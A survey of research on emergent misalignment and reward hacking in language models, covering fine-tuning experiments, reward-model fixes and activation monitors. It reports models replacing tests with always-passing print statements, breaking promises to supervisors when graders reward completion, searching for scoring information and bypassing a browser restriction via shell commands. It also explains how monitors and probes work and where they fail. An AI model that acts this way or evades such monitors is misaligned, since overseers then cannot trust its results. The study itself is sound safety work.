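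To keep the fault narrow, the model would have to strengthen the persona only on programming requests, or use a separate feature for insecure code. If every training example is a programming request, nothing in the data penalizes the simpler solution of strengthening the persona everywhere. Costa and Vicente cite research suggesting that broad misalignment is easier for models to learn than a fault confined to one subject.

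Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, show that a model can learn to confine a persona to prompts with a trigger when the training data require it. They trained a model on 500 examples with a trigger phrase followed by a malicious answer, and 500 with the same kind of question but no trigger and a normal answer. The model then expressed the malicious character strongly when the trigger was present and hardly at all without it.

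Su and colleagues describe character as a *latent variable*, meaning a hidden quantity that affects many kinds of behaviour. In their main experiment, they had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars in the voice of an evil assistant, then fine-tuned two models on the answers. This caused far more misalignment than training on incorrect advice. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the spread doesn't depend on the model losing knowledge.

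The evil answers expressed malice openly, which makes this comparison less surprising. Training on incorrect advice had almost no effect in that experiment, but in the study by Vetter and colleagues, training the same Llama model on subtly harmful advice made 23 to 27 per cent of its answers misaligned. The two studies used different data and grading rules, which may explain the disagreement.

Su and colleagues say that the model acquires character during fine-tuning, which would suggest a new feature, but their internal evidence doesn't settle whether the feature is new. They measured how far activations lay along a direction associated with evil behaviour and found that larger values went with more evil answers. An existing feature that fires more strongly after fine-tuning would give the same result. They also acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

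### Spillover through shared weights

Persona features may not be necessary to explain why narrow training has wide effects. Vetter and colleagues describe Minegishi and colleagues' geometric account, in which training data are more likely to cause misalignment if their features lie close to toxic ones. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, gives a more general account based on a model's weights.

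The simplest case is a linear model, f(x) = θ·x. To change its output on a training input x₁ by an amount r, gradient descent makes the smallest change to the weights that will do so:

Δθ = r x₁ / ‖x₁‖²

The output on another input x₂ then changes by

r (x₁·x₂) / ‖x₁‖²

If x₁ is (1, 0) and x₂ is (0.6, 0.8), the output for x₂ changes by 0.6r. If x₂ is (6, 8), it changes by 6r, even though x₂ is much further from x₁. The output stays the same only for inputs perpendicular to x₁.

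For non-linear models, the gradients of the output with respect to the weights take the place of the inputs. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the average squared change on other inputs is at least proportional to

γ² × (average squared change on the training examples)

where γ measures how much the two sets of gradients overlap in the direction where they overlap least. In experiments on small artificial models, a penalty on weight changes kept the weights closer to their starting values but did not prevent spillover.

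The theorem covers lazy training on a small number of examples, and the bound weakens as that number grows. Experiments on emergent misalignment typically use several thousand examples, and nobody has measured γ in them. The theorem also implies only that other outputs will change, not that they will become harmful.

The persona account could explain the direction of the change. If insecure code and harmful advice both depend on the same persona feature, their gradients will overlap on the weights that control it. Lazy training leaves a network's features mostly unchanged, so this kind of spread would be a routing change.

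### Signs of a representation change

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training, as well as strengthening a bad persona, damages the model's ability to represent different characters. They call this damage *persona-model collapse*. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 different people. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19 per cent to 73 per cent after training on insecure code, compared with 48 per cent after training on secure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent, though most of that decline also occurred with secure code.

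They then recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 personas and estimated how many directions the personas varied along. Their measure, the *participation ratio*, is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one direction. The ratio was lower after insecure code than in the original model or after secure code, most clearly in the final layers.

The ratio can fall without the model losing any features. Ten directions with a variance of 1 each give a ratio of 10. If one variance rises to 10 and the others stay the same, the ratio falls to 19²/109, or about 3.3, although all ten directions remain. Strengthening a single evil-persona feature could therefore lower the ratio. Probing for individual character traits before and after training would help show whether the model lost features or strengthened one. The experiment also used only one training run for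 each kind of code.

Whether training on insecure code causes misalignment evidently depends on the starting model as well as the code's content. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of the OLMo3 language model on the same insecure code. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly from earlier to later checkpoints.

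Wen and colleagues conjecture that the representations supporting this kind of generalization suddenly break and recover, but they did not measure them. Their other tests are compatible with a routing explanation. In one, they gave the 32-billion-weight model roughly 90 biographical facts about Adolf Hitler without naming him. From two trillion training tokens onwards, the model could name him about 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on questions that depended on his identity, such as the name of his doctor, varied between 20 and 95 per cent from one checkpoint to the next. The model could apparently identify him throughout but did not always use his identity to answer other questions. Probing each checkpoint for persona features would show whether something similar happens in emergent misalignment.

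### Blocking features during training

If the fault spreads through particular features, preventing the model from using them during training should stop the spread but leave the narrow fault in place. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) tests this by removing chosen directions from the activations throughout training. Researchers find candidate directions with an SAE or principal component analysis, then select those that respond to unwanted concepts such as crime or violence.

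Using directions found with principal component analysis, CAFT reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Both models could still write insecure code. Models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned at the same level of insecure coding, so CAFT didn't work simply by limiting how much the models learned. Removing random directions, or just the most prominent ones, reduced misalignment less.

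CAFT can block ordinary shortcuts too. In one task, a person's profession predicted the correct pronoun in every fine-tuning example, and the researchers reversed the correlation for testing. Across this and similar tasks, CAFT raised accuracy from near zero to near 100 per cent in some cases. The language models probably already had the core feature and began to use it once the shortcut was unavailable. CAFT failed on some tasks where researchers could not separate two closely related grammatical concepts.

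Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of removing directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. For features that harmful training strengthens, they added this penalty to the training error:

λ Σ_k max(0, a_k,now(x) − a_k,before(x))²

The penalty is zero unless a feature becomes stronger than it was in the original model, and λ sets the penalty's weight. For features that harmful training weakens, the penalty instead applies when they become weaker than in the original model.

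Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40 per cent of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 per cent and a very strong one to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were then incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad training data. Across six subjects, one setting reduced misalignment by an average of 93 per cent, while the models' tendency to give the bad advice they were trained on fell by only about 4 per cent. Penalizing random features, or features chosen only because they had changed most, reduced misalignment partially at best.

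With longer training, the misalignment gradually returned. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the one with the penalty, so its return did not require changes to later layers. Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answer removed the misalignment, which places the cause at or before that layer.

A second search found other features in the same SAE that could steer misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. The model had probably switched to other existing features, though some of the signal may lie in directions the SAE does not capture. Blocking one set of features shows that training normally uses it, but not that training can use only that set.

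### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

Reward hacking can arise by accident, unlike insecure code and deliberately bad advice, which are artificial training data. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learns to hack rewards in production reinforcement learning can become more broadly misaligned. Costa and Vicente cite this as one of several ways to induce emergent misalignment.

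Wang and colleagues found a more limited spread. They trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, and it showed no misalignment on their main test. But it became more likely to deceive, make things up and sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature was more active than before. In an earlier experiment, the feature strengthened when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, before any misalignment appeared in the answers. A feature's activity can therefore change well before a standard behavioural test detects the effects.

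## Does reward hacking use concepts the model already had?

Reward hacking probably relies at least partly on concepts the model already had. The most direct evidence comes from small language models that learned to rewrite the tests for their own code. As they cheated more, their activations moved along a direction that had represented gaming a metric since before this training. This doesn't rule out new features, and the models still cheated more than half the time when researchers blocked the direction. The evidence for misrouting is stronger in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, because editing only their last layer makes them much harder to fool.

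### Learning to rewrite the tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems. They chose models from late 2024, before developers routinely used reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so that any hacking would come from the experiment. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested it.

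At each step, the models wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, and training reinforced the answers that earned more than the average for their problem. Both models went through the same three phases in all five training runs:

1. **Steps 0 to 10.** Many answers rewrote the test function, but the new tests were real checks that the models' own programs failed.
2. **Steps 10 to 25.** The models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
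3. **From about step 25.** The models replaced the tests with print statements that always passed. This kind of answer dominated the rest of training.

Some of the early test rewriting may not have been cheating. The models wrote some tests that their own programs failed, which a model trying to cheat would be unlikely to do. They may just have had a habit of writing tests alongside code.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. Phi kept solving easier problems honestly and never reached the third phase, though Llama did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models began to hack successfully.

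### A direction for gaming a metric

To look inside the models, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. In one pair, a metric rewards closing support tickets. The first speaker plans to close them without fixing anything, while the second plans to fix the underlying problem. The researchers averaged the difference in activations over 60 of these pairs:

d = (1/60) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

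Here hᵢ⁺ comes from the shortcut sentence in each pair and hᵢ⁻ from the honest one. This "shortcut" direction correctly classified all 20 remaining pairs. Wu and Tang used the same method to find directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

They then recomputed the directions after training and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the originals, whether or not the model had been able to rewrite its tests. But the models' use of the shortcut direction changed. Answers' shortcut scores, h·d, rose as hacking became more common and stayed flat in models without access to the tests. The score separated hacks from other answers with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. The deception score rose only modestly, and the evaluation score hardly changed in Llama.

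Reward hacking looks like a change in when the model's existing concepts fire. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) reports that a monitor built on an earlier checkpoint still detected hacking after reinforcement learning had amplified it, which is compatible with this interpretation.

"Shortcut" is a broad name for this direction. The published examples are about exploiting a metric, a survey or an evaluator, which is close to reward hacking itself. Since both sentences in a pair mention the metric, the difference between them should mostly capture the intention to exploit it. The models apparently had this concept before they learned to hack anything in the experiment.

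### What the stable directions leave open

The similarity of 0.99 shows that the models still distinguished the everyday sentences in the same way. It does not cover concepts that Wu and Tang did not test, such as "this test always passes". In the earlier fine-tuning study of Gemma 3 1B, activations also stayed very similar on average, but many individual features switched on or off.

A higher shortcut score doesn't prove that the old feature is firing either, because any feature whose direction overlaps with d can raise the score. Suppose d has length 1 and training creates a new feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with d. When the new feature fires with strength 10, it adds 3 to the shortcut score, even if the old feature doesn't fire. The comparison directions don't rule this out, because a new feature for tests that always pass could easily lie closer to "gaming a metric"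 than to "formality".

Ablation gives more direct evidence. During training, Wu and Tang removed any positive component along d while the models were writing their answers. Phi's hacking rate fell from 99.9 to 72.3 per cent and Llama's from 78.9 to 53.4 per cent. The direction therefore seems to have some influence, but the models could learn to hack without it. Wu and Tang do not report the opposite test, steering the original models along d to see whether they start to rewrite their tests.

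The print statements in the third phase were a new strategy, but they did not necessarily require a new feature. Both models could already write print statements and test functions. With 256 answers per step, training sampled 6,400 answers in the first 25 steps. If the original model wrote an always-passing test only once in 1,000 answers, about six would have appeared, and training would have reinforced them because they earned unusually high rewards. Researchers could sample the original model several thousand times to see whether it ever used this strategy. They could also train a probe on the original model to distinguish real tests from ones that always pass. If the probe failed at every layer, but a probe on the model after training succeeded, that would be good evidence of a new feature.

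### Weight updates that change direction

A study from May 2026 found a larger change, though in the weights rather than the activations. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. They subtracted each weight matrix's starting values from its current ones and used singular value decomposition to split the difference ΔW into simple parts. The effect of the update on an activation h is then

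ΔW h = σ₁u₁(v₁·h) + σ₂u₂(v₂·h) + …

Each v is an input direction that the update responds to, the matching u is the direction of the output it adds in response, and the matching σ measures the size of that part of the update.

In training without hacking, the main output direction, u₁, had an average similarity of about 0.8 between steps 20 and 80. In training with hacking, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in a few layers.

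This does not establish that the model formed new features, because u₁ could have turned towards a direction that already encoded something useful, such as the loophole. Deng and colleagues did not compare the input directions, v. We would also expect the model's updates to change direction between steps 20 and 80, with or without a new feature. Ordinary training reached a high rate of hacking within about 50 steps, so the model was probably learning the task at step 20 and had learned the loophole by step 80. Comparing u₁ with feature directions from the original model would be more informative.

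Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent reward hacking. They trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main output directions of the update, and then restricted reinforcement learning updates to those directions. After two passes through the data, true reward on problems without the loophole was 0 with ordinary training and between 0.51 and 0.53 with the restriction. The restriction didn't lower the peak reward, so it did not simply stop the model from learning.

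With five or ten allowed directions, the model avoided hacking for only about 200 steps. The restriction's success suggests that the update usually has to write outside the clean directions for the model to hack, but those other directions could still belong to features the model already had. Comparing the clean directions with randomly chosen ones would show how much the clean ones matter.

### Reasoning about the grader

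A model might also hack because it represents its grader, the program or model that scores its answers, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model does this.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of an agent that drives a boat in circles to collect points, hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A model that avoids cheating only because a grader might catch it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, adds that a model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning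 about reward. So hacking doesn't require a concept of a grader, which fits the nearly flat evaluation score in Wu and Tang's Llama model.

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some feature f of the answers and the developer preferred its opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If R is the share of answers with feature f, the measure is

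gap = R(grader wants f, developer does not) − R(developer wants f, grader does not)

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers measured this gap in checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then either break the promise or fail the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

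| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The large gap therefore comes mostly from the checkpoint becoming more honest after reading that the grader rewarded honesty.

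The tendency to side with the grader also grew on coding style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, while preferences between other authorities changed little. Training specifically for reward hacking had a similar effect, raising the average gap in gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 points.

These measurements are of behaviour, so they can't show whether training created a grader feature or made more use of an existing one. Højmark and colleagues expect any capable model to represent its user, developer and grader, and expect these concepts to sharpen as models improve. In their early experiments, models reliably learned the new facts well enough to answer direct questions about them, but often failed to act on them in other tasks. A model can evidently have information about what its grader wants without using it. If the earlier o3 checkpoint answers direct questions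 about its grader as well as the late one does, greater use of that information would better explain the growing gap.

Højmark and colleagues summarize results from Anthropic that come closer to an answer. Linear probes on Claude Fable 5 showed that the model represents easy-to-hack environments differently from hard-to-hack ones, and that this difference grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, which shows that this representation has a causal effect. But the difference between easy and hard environments could have grown because an existing feature became more active or because a new one formed. Fitting new probes to the model from before reinforcement learning, and testing them on held-out environments, would help distinguish these explanations.

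### Reward models that weight the wrong feature

The misrouting can also start outside the language model. A reward model is often a language model with a new last layer that gives each answer a single score:

r = w·h

This is the same calculation that a classifier uses for one label, so it can go wrong in the same way. If w gives polished writing much more weight than correctness, a polished wrong answer will outscore a plain correct one. A language model trained on this score will learn to write polished answers even if all its features work properly. A repair to the language model alone won't last, because further training on the same reward would bring the fault back.

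*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on 967 pairs of answers. The bad answer in each pair resembled the good one in length and structure but contained a flaw meant to win approval, such as an invented authority. The models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs overall. But when the bad answer left out necessary caveats, one model preferred the good answer only 21 per cent of the time.

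Their repair changes only w:

1. Choose the three or four kinds of flaw in legal and other professional answers that the reward model handles worst.
2. For each kind, take the pairs in which the model preferred the bad answer, and average the difference between the activations for the bad and good answers.
3. Find the part of w that lies in the space spanned by these average differences, and subtract α times that part:

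w_new = w − αPw

Here P projects a vector onto that space. With α = 1, the reward model ignores the directions associated with the flaws. The researchers selected values of α between 1.1 and 2.5, so every edited model penalized these directions. At α = 2.5, for example, the weight on them is −1.5 times its original value.

All eight models became better at recognizing the targeted flaws. The paper reports an average improvement of 21.1 percentage points, but its results for individual models average 24. Accuracy on the other flaws changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points. The edit doesn't change any earlier layer, so the activations must already have contained most of the information needed to tell good answers from bad ones, which is strong evidence of a readout fault.

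Liu and colleagues also split each direction into a part related to style and a remainder. On average, removing only the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points, removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that the two parts interact. But the score is linear, so the effects of the two edits on it add, and the interaction may appear only because accuracy counts which answer scores higher and ignores the margin. If a bad answer leads by 1.0 and each edit reduces its lead by 0.6, the bad answer still wins after either edit alone but loses after both.

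The researchers did not train a language model with the edited rewards. A model trained on them might hack less, or it might find flaws that the edit did not fix.

### Splitting a reward into features

Outsiders often lack access to the original reward model, so *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward from behaviour. The researchers train a separate network to pick out a trained language model's answer from among answers the same model gave before that training. The network's score for an answer serves as the reconstructed reward. In tests where the researchers knew the true reward, its rank correlation with the reconstructed reward was 0.81 to 0.89.

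They then train a sparse autoencoder on the network's last activations and write the reward as

R = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant

where fᵢ is how strongly feature i fires and ωᵢ is the dot product of its direction with the weights of the last layer. A feature counts as suspicious if it raises the reward on known hacked answers and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. This picked out 22 features in a model that wrote needlessly long answers, including ones for repetition and list-like padding. It picked out 19 in an overcautious model, mostly for refusals and hedging. The combined contribution of such features identified hacked answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the original reward or simple rules such as length.

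Beigi and colleagues tested four repairs on the language models. They retrained the models on the reward without the suspicious features, subtracted those features as a penalty, capped the features' total contribution, or fine-tuned the models on their own best answers. The penalty reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent without reducing refusals of harmful ones. Fine-tuning reduced refusals of harmless requests to 11.5 per cent, which suggests that the overcautious model could still produce good answers but gave them too rarely.

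The features are weaker evidence about the language model, because they belong to the reconstruction network. Many rewards can also explain the same behaviour. The method therefore describes what training seems to have rewarded, but not which features the language model or the original reward model contains.

### Penalizing the shortcut score

Wu and Tang used their shortcut direction in a repair as well. For each answer, let z be the number of standard deviations by which its shortcut score exceeds the average for the same problem. If z is positive, the reward r becomes

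r′ = r(1 − α·sigmoid(z))

and otherwise it stays the same. The sigmoid of a positive number lies between 0.5 and 1. With α = 1, a hack therefore still earns something, and Phi hacked 84.0 per cent of the time. With α = 2, the reward for a hack with a high shortcut score becomes negative, and the rate fell to 24.9 per cent. The table compares this version with the alternatives. The researchers measured hacking with access to the tests and honest solutions without it.

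| Training | Phi hacks | Phi solves honestly | Llama hacks | Llama solves honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a model that reads the answers | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty on the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The penalty's success shows that the shortcut score identifies hacks well. It is much weaker evidence that hacking depends on the shortcut feature, because any accurate detector could supply the same penalty, and a judge that read only the text of the answers did nearly as well. The shortcut scores of the remaining hacks would be better evidence. If they are low, the models have probably found a way to hack that makes little use of the shortcut feature.

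### Confining the hack to removable neurons

Penalties can also teach a model to hack in ways that the detector misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, avoid this by leaving the reward unchanged and controlling which weights learn from a hack. They adapt an idea from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) called gradient routing, in which "routing" refers to where learning takes place instead of which features fire. Their method, GRAFT, has three steps:

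1. Freeze the original model and add two equal sets of new neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to remove later.
2. During training, let a monitor flag hacks. Flagged answers update only the removable neurons, while all other answers update both sets.
3. Delete the removable neurons.

Alongside this, the researchers usually train the model with only the permanent neurons switched on, so that it still works after the deletion.

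In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved number puzzles and returned a solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat in three ways, but the monitor detected only the replacement of the test with a trivial one. When the researchers penalized detected hacks, the model switched to an undetected kind, which it used about 26 per cent of the time. With GRAFT, it hacked in up to 38 per cent of answers during training but in only 1.6 per cent after the deletion. In a version of the task that made hacking impossible, it also solved at least 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When both sets of neurons learned from every answer, deleting one set left a hacking rate of about 22 per cent.

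GRAFT determines where the change is made, so its success doesn't show where ordinary training would have put it. Its success also doesn't show whether the change was to routing or representation. A new neuron can respond to an existing feature and write along another existing direction, which would be a routing change, or it can help build a feature the model lacked, which would be a representation change.

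How the hacking carried over to other tasks is a better clue. Ward and colleagues tested the model on programming problems with visible tests. With the removable neurons in place, it hard-coded the expected answers in 30.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 8.8 per cent for the original model and 7.6 per cent after the neurons were deleted. The number puzzles had offered no chance to hard-code answers, so the neurons probably amplified a tendency the model already had. However, the effect depended on prompts that resembled the training format. In four of five versions that differed more from that format, the hacking rate stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original model's.

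It is less clear why GRAFT also prevents hacks that the monitor misses. On the number puzzles, a model that was already cheating in one way had little to gain from trying others, so the undetected kinds never became common and the deletion had little to undo. Another possibility is that the removable neurons come to contain features for hacking, and an undetected hack then strengthens those features instead of creating new ones in the permanent neurons. Ward and colleagues call this *absorption* and describe their evidence for it as weak.

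A larger experiment shows that GRAFT can suppress hacks the model could already produce, as well as undo what it learned. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of other models' programming work, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. They then told both the original model and the GRAFT model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The original model cheated about 30 per cent of the time, and the GRAFT model never did. The frozen weights could evidently already produce hacks, so the permanent neurons must have learned to suppress them. This experiment used only one training run per method, and Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments cover only small models and simple monitors.

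GRAFT could also allow a cleaner test for new features than ordinary fine-tuning. The original weights stay frozen, so researchers can compare the original model's features with the directions in which the removable neurons write, without worrying that training has rotated the old features. If the neurons mostly respond to existing features and write along existing directions, the hack is a routing change. If they let a probe read a property that no probe could find in the original model, training has created a new feature.

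## How can a known concept used in the wrong place be caught?

If a fault comes from an old concept firing in the wrong place, an auditor can choose the concept in advance and monitor it. Auditors usually use an *activation monitor*, a probe or SAE feature that raises an alarm when the concept fires strongly while the model runs. These monitors take little compute and can find cheating that doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning. But most alarms are false when cheating is rare enough, and a model often learns to evade a monitor if training penalizes it for setting off alarms.

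### Building an activation monitor

1. Choose the concept and decide which behaviour counts as an instance of it.
2. Collect pairs of examples that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible.
3. Fit a probe that turns activations into a score.
4. Set the alarm threshold using fresh examples that lack the concept.
5. Test the monitor on a kind of hack that played no part in the earlier steps.

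The second step largely determines what the monitor detects. The simplest probe takes the average activation on hacking examples and subtracts the average on honest ones. Suppose the hacking examples also talk about tests more than the honest ones do. The resulting direction is then roughly

d ≈ Δ_c φ_c + Δ_s φ_s

where φ_c and φ_s are the directions for cheating and for talk about tests, and each Δ is the average difference between the two groups. Unless Δ_s is close to zero, the monitor will also respond to honest discussion of tests. Wu and Tang avoided this problem in their everyday sentences by mentioning the metric in both halves of each pair.

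The last step is easy to weaken by accident. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes an SAE-based monitor for three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. It was trained on two versions of each model, one fine-tuned only on reward hacks and the other only on ordinary instructions. It was tested on new versions fine-tuned on mixtures with 5 to 90 per cent hacks. But the hacks came from the same dataset, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a different kind of cheating.

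In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained their main probes on data from outside the tasks they wanted to monitor. They set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the harmless validation examples would raise an alarm. Those examples also came from outside the monitored tasks, so the false-alarm rate on the tasks themselves could be higher or lower than 5 per cent.

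### Probes for reward hacking in large open models

*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, applies this approach to much larger models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. The models hacked in 50 to 96 per cent of their attempts, a broad count that includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory as well as more obvious cheating.

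The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. To check that it wasn't just a quirk of the code, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test, and another described an image-translation system that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents something like gaming a metric in general. But the models had already been trained, so the result doesn't show whether the concept existed before the models learned to hack.

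Goodfire reports that the probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch hacks missed by other language models that read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from March 2025, used GPT-4o to monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini and found that this could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. But this kind of monitor depends on the model writing down what it is doing.

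Probes also take less compute. A linear probe needs one dot product per token, using activations the model has already computed, while a second language model has to read the whole transcript. Probes' advantage in accuracy may be smaller. In Wu and Tang's experiment, a penalty from a model that read the answers reduced hacking nearly as much as a penalty based on activations.

### How many alarms are real

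A monitor's usefulness also depends on how common hacking is. If hacks occur in a share p of runs, and the monitor detects a share D of them but also flags a share F of honest runs, then

share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 runs contain hacks, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of hacks and falsely flags 1 per cent of honest runs. It catches 95 of the 100 hacks and also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest runs, so about 49 per cent of its 194 alarms are real.

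The next table keeps detection at 95 per cent and varies the other two numbers. These are calculations, not measurements of any real monitor.

| Runs with a hack | Real alarms at 1% false alarms | Real alarms at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 20% | 96% | 83% |
| 1% | 49% | 16% |
| 0.06% | 5% | 1% |

Real rates cover most of this range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports figures from a second language model that reviewed training episodes. The reviewer judged that the model cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06 per cent of episodes in a large family of coding environments. The rate of attempts was roughly 20 per cent in the environments the model shared with its recent predecessors. The same monitor's alarms could therefore be mostly correct or almost all false, depending on whether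 the auditor is looking for attempts or for rewarded cheating.

A monitor can also be poor even when most of its alarms are real. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tested a text monitor on automatically written prompts, some of which told a model to hack. In one setting, about 95 per cent of flagged prompts caused hacking in at least a fifth of the answers. But the monitor also flagged 30 of the 56 prompts that caused little or no hacking, a false-alarm rate of 54 per cent. The share of real alarms was still high because nearly every prompt in that setting described the hack, which left few harmless ones to flag. In two other settings, the false-alarm rate was 4 to 5 per cent, yet the share of real alarms was almost the same.

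For the rarest events, even a good monitor can only narrow the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A first scan of the text for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. Applied to all 481 million transcripts, a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 4.8 million.

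### Monitoring a training run with SAE features

In April 2026 Anthropic described its first large-scale use of SAE features to monitor reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, gives the procedure:

1. Researchers list concepts such as reward hacking, deception and unsafe behaviour, and use contrasting pairs of examples to find matching features in an SAE trained about two-thirds of the way through the network.
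2. They regularly sample training transcripts and record each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
3. They flag a transcript if that value reaches the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. Claude sorts the flagged transcripts into groups and removes those where the feature fired for an uninteresting reason, such as reading about the concept or writing fiction.
5. People review the most worrying groups.

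Calibrating on whole transcripts matters because a long transcript gives a feature many chances to fire. If each token had an independent 0.001 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, a transcript of 10,000 tokens would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one. The fourth step is necessary because using many features also increases false alarms. If 50 independent features each flagged 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts, about 39 per cent of ordinary transcripts would receive at least one flag. The true figure would be lower because real features overlap.

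In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for information about how the task would be scored and eventually found it. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired during the search. In another, the model got around a restriction in a web browser task by opening an application finder and running shell commands from it. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security fired as it did so.

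These examples show that the monitor can find real problems, but not what share of them it finds. The 99th-percentile threshold determines roughly how many ordinary transcripts each feature flags, but measuring the share of hacks it catches would require transcripts in which people had already identified the hacks.

The September card for Mythos 5.1 describes a different order, in which Anthropic first used behaviour to flag transcripts and then had Claude examine them with a tool that translates activations into text. This avoids detailed analysis of ordinary transcripts, but it can't find a hack that the behavioural monitors missed.

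### Why a concept's presence is not enough

A model that refuses to cheat may represent cheating just as clearly as one that cheats. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model tried to add a dangerous permission to a script, and a safety classifier blocked it. A "policy violation" feature fired during the attempt and again when the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate. An alarm based only on this feature would flag both the attempt and the acknowledgement.

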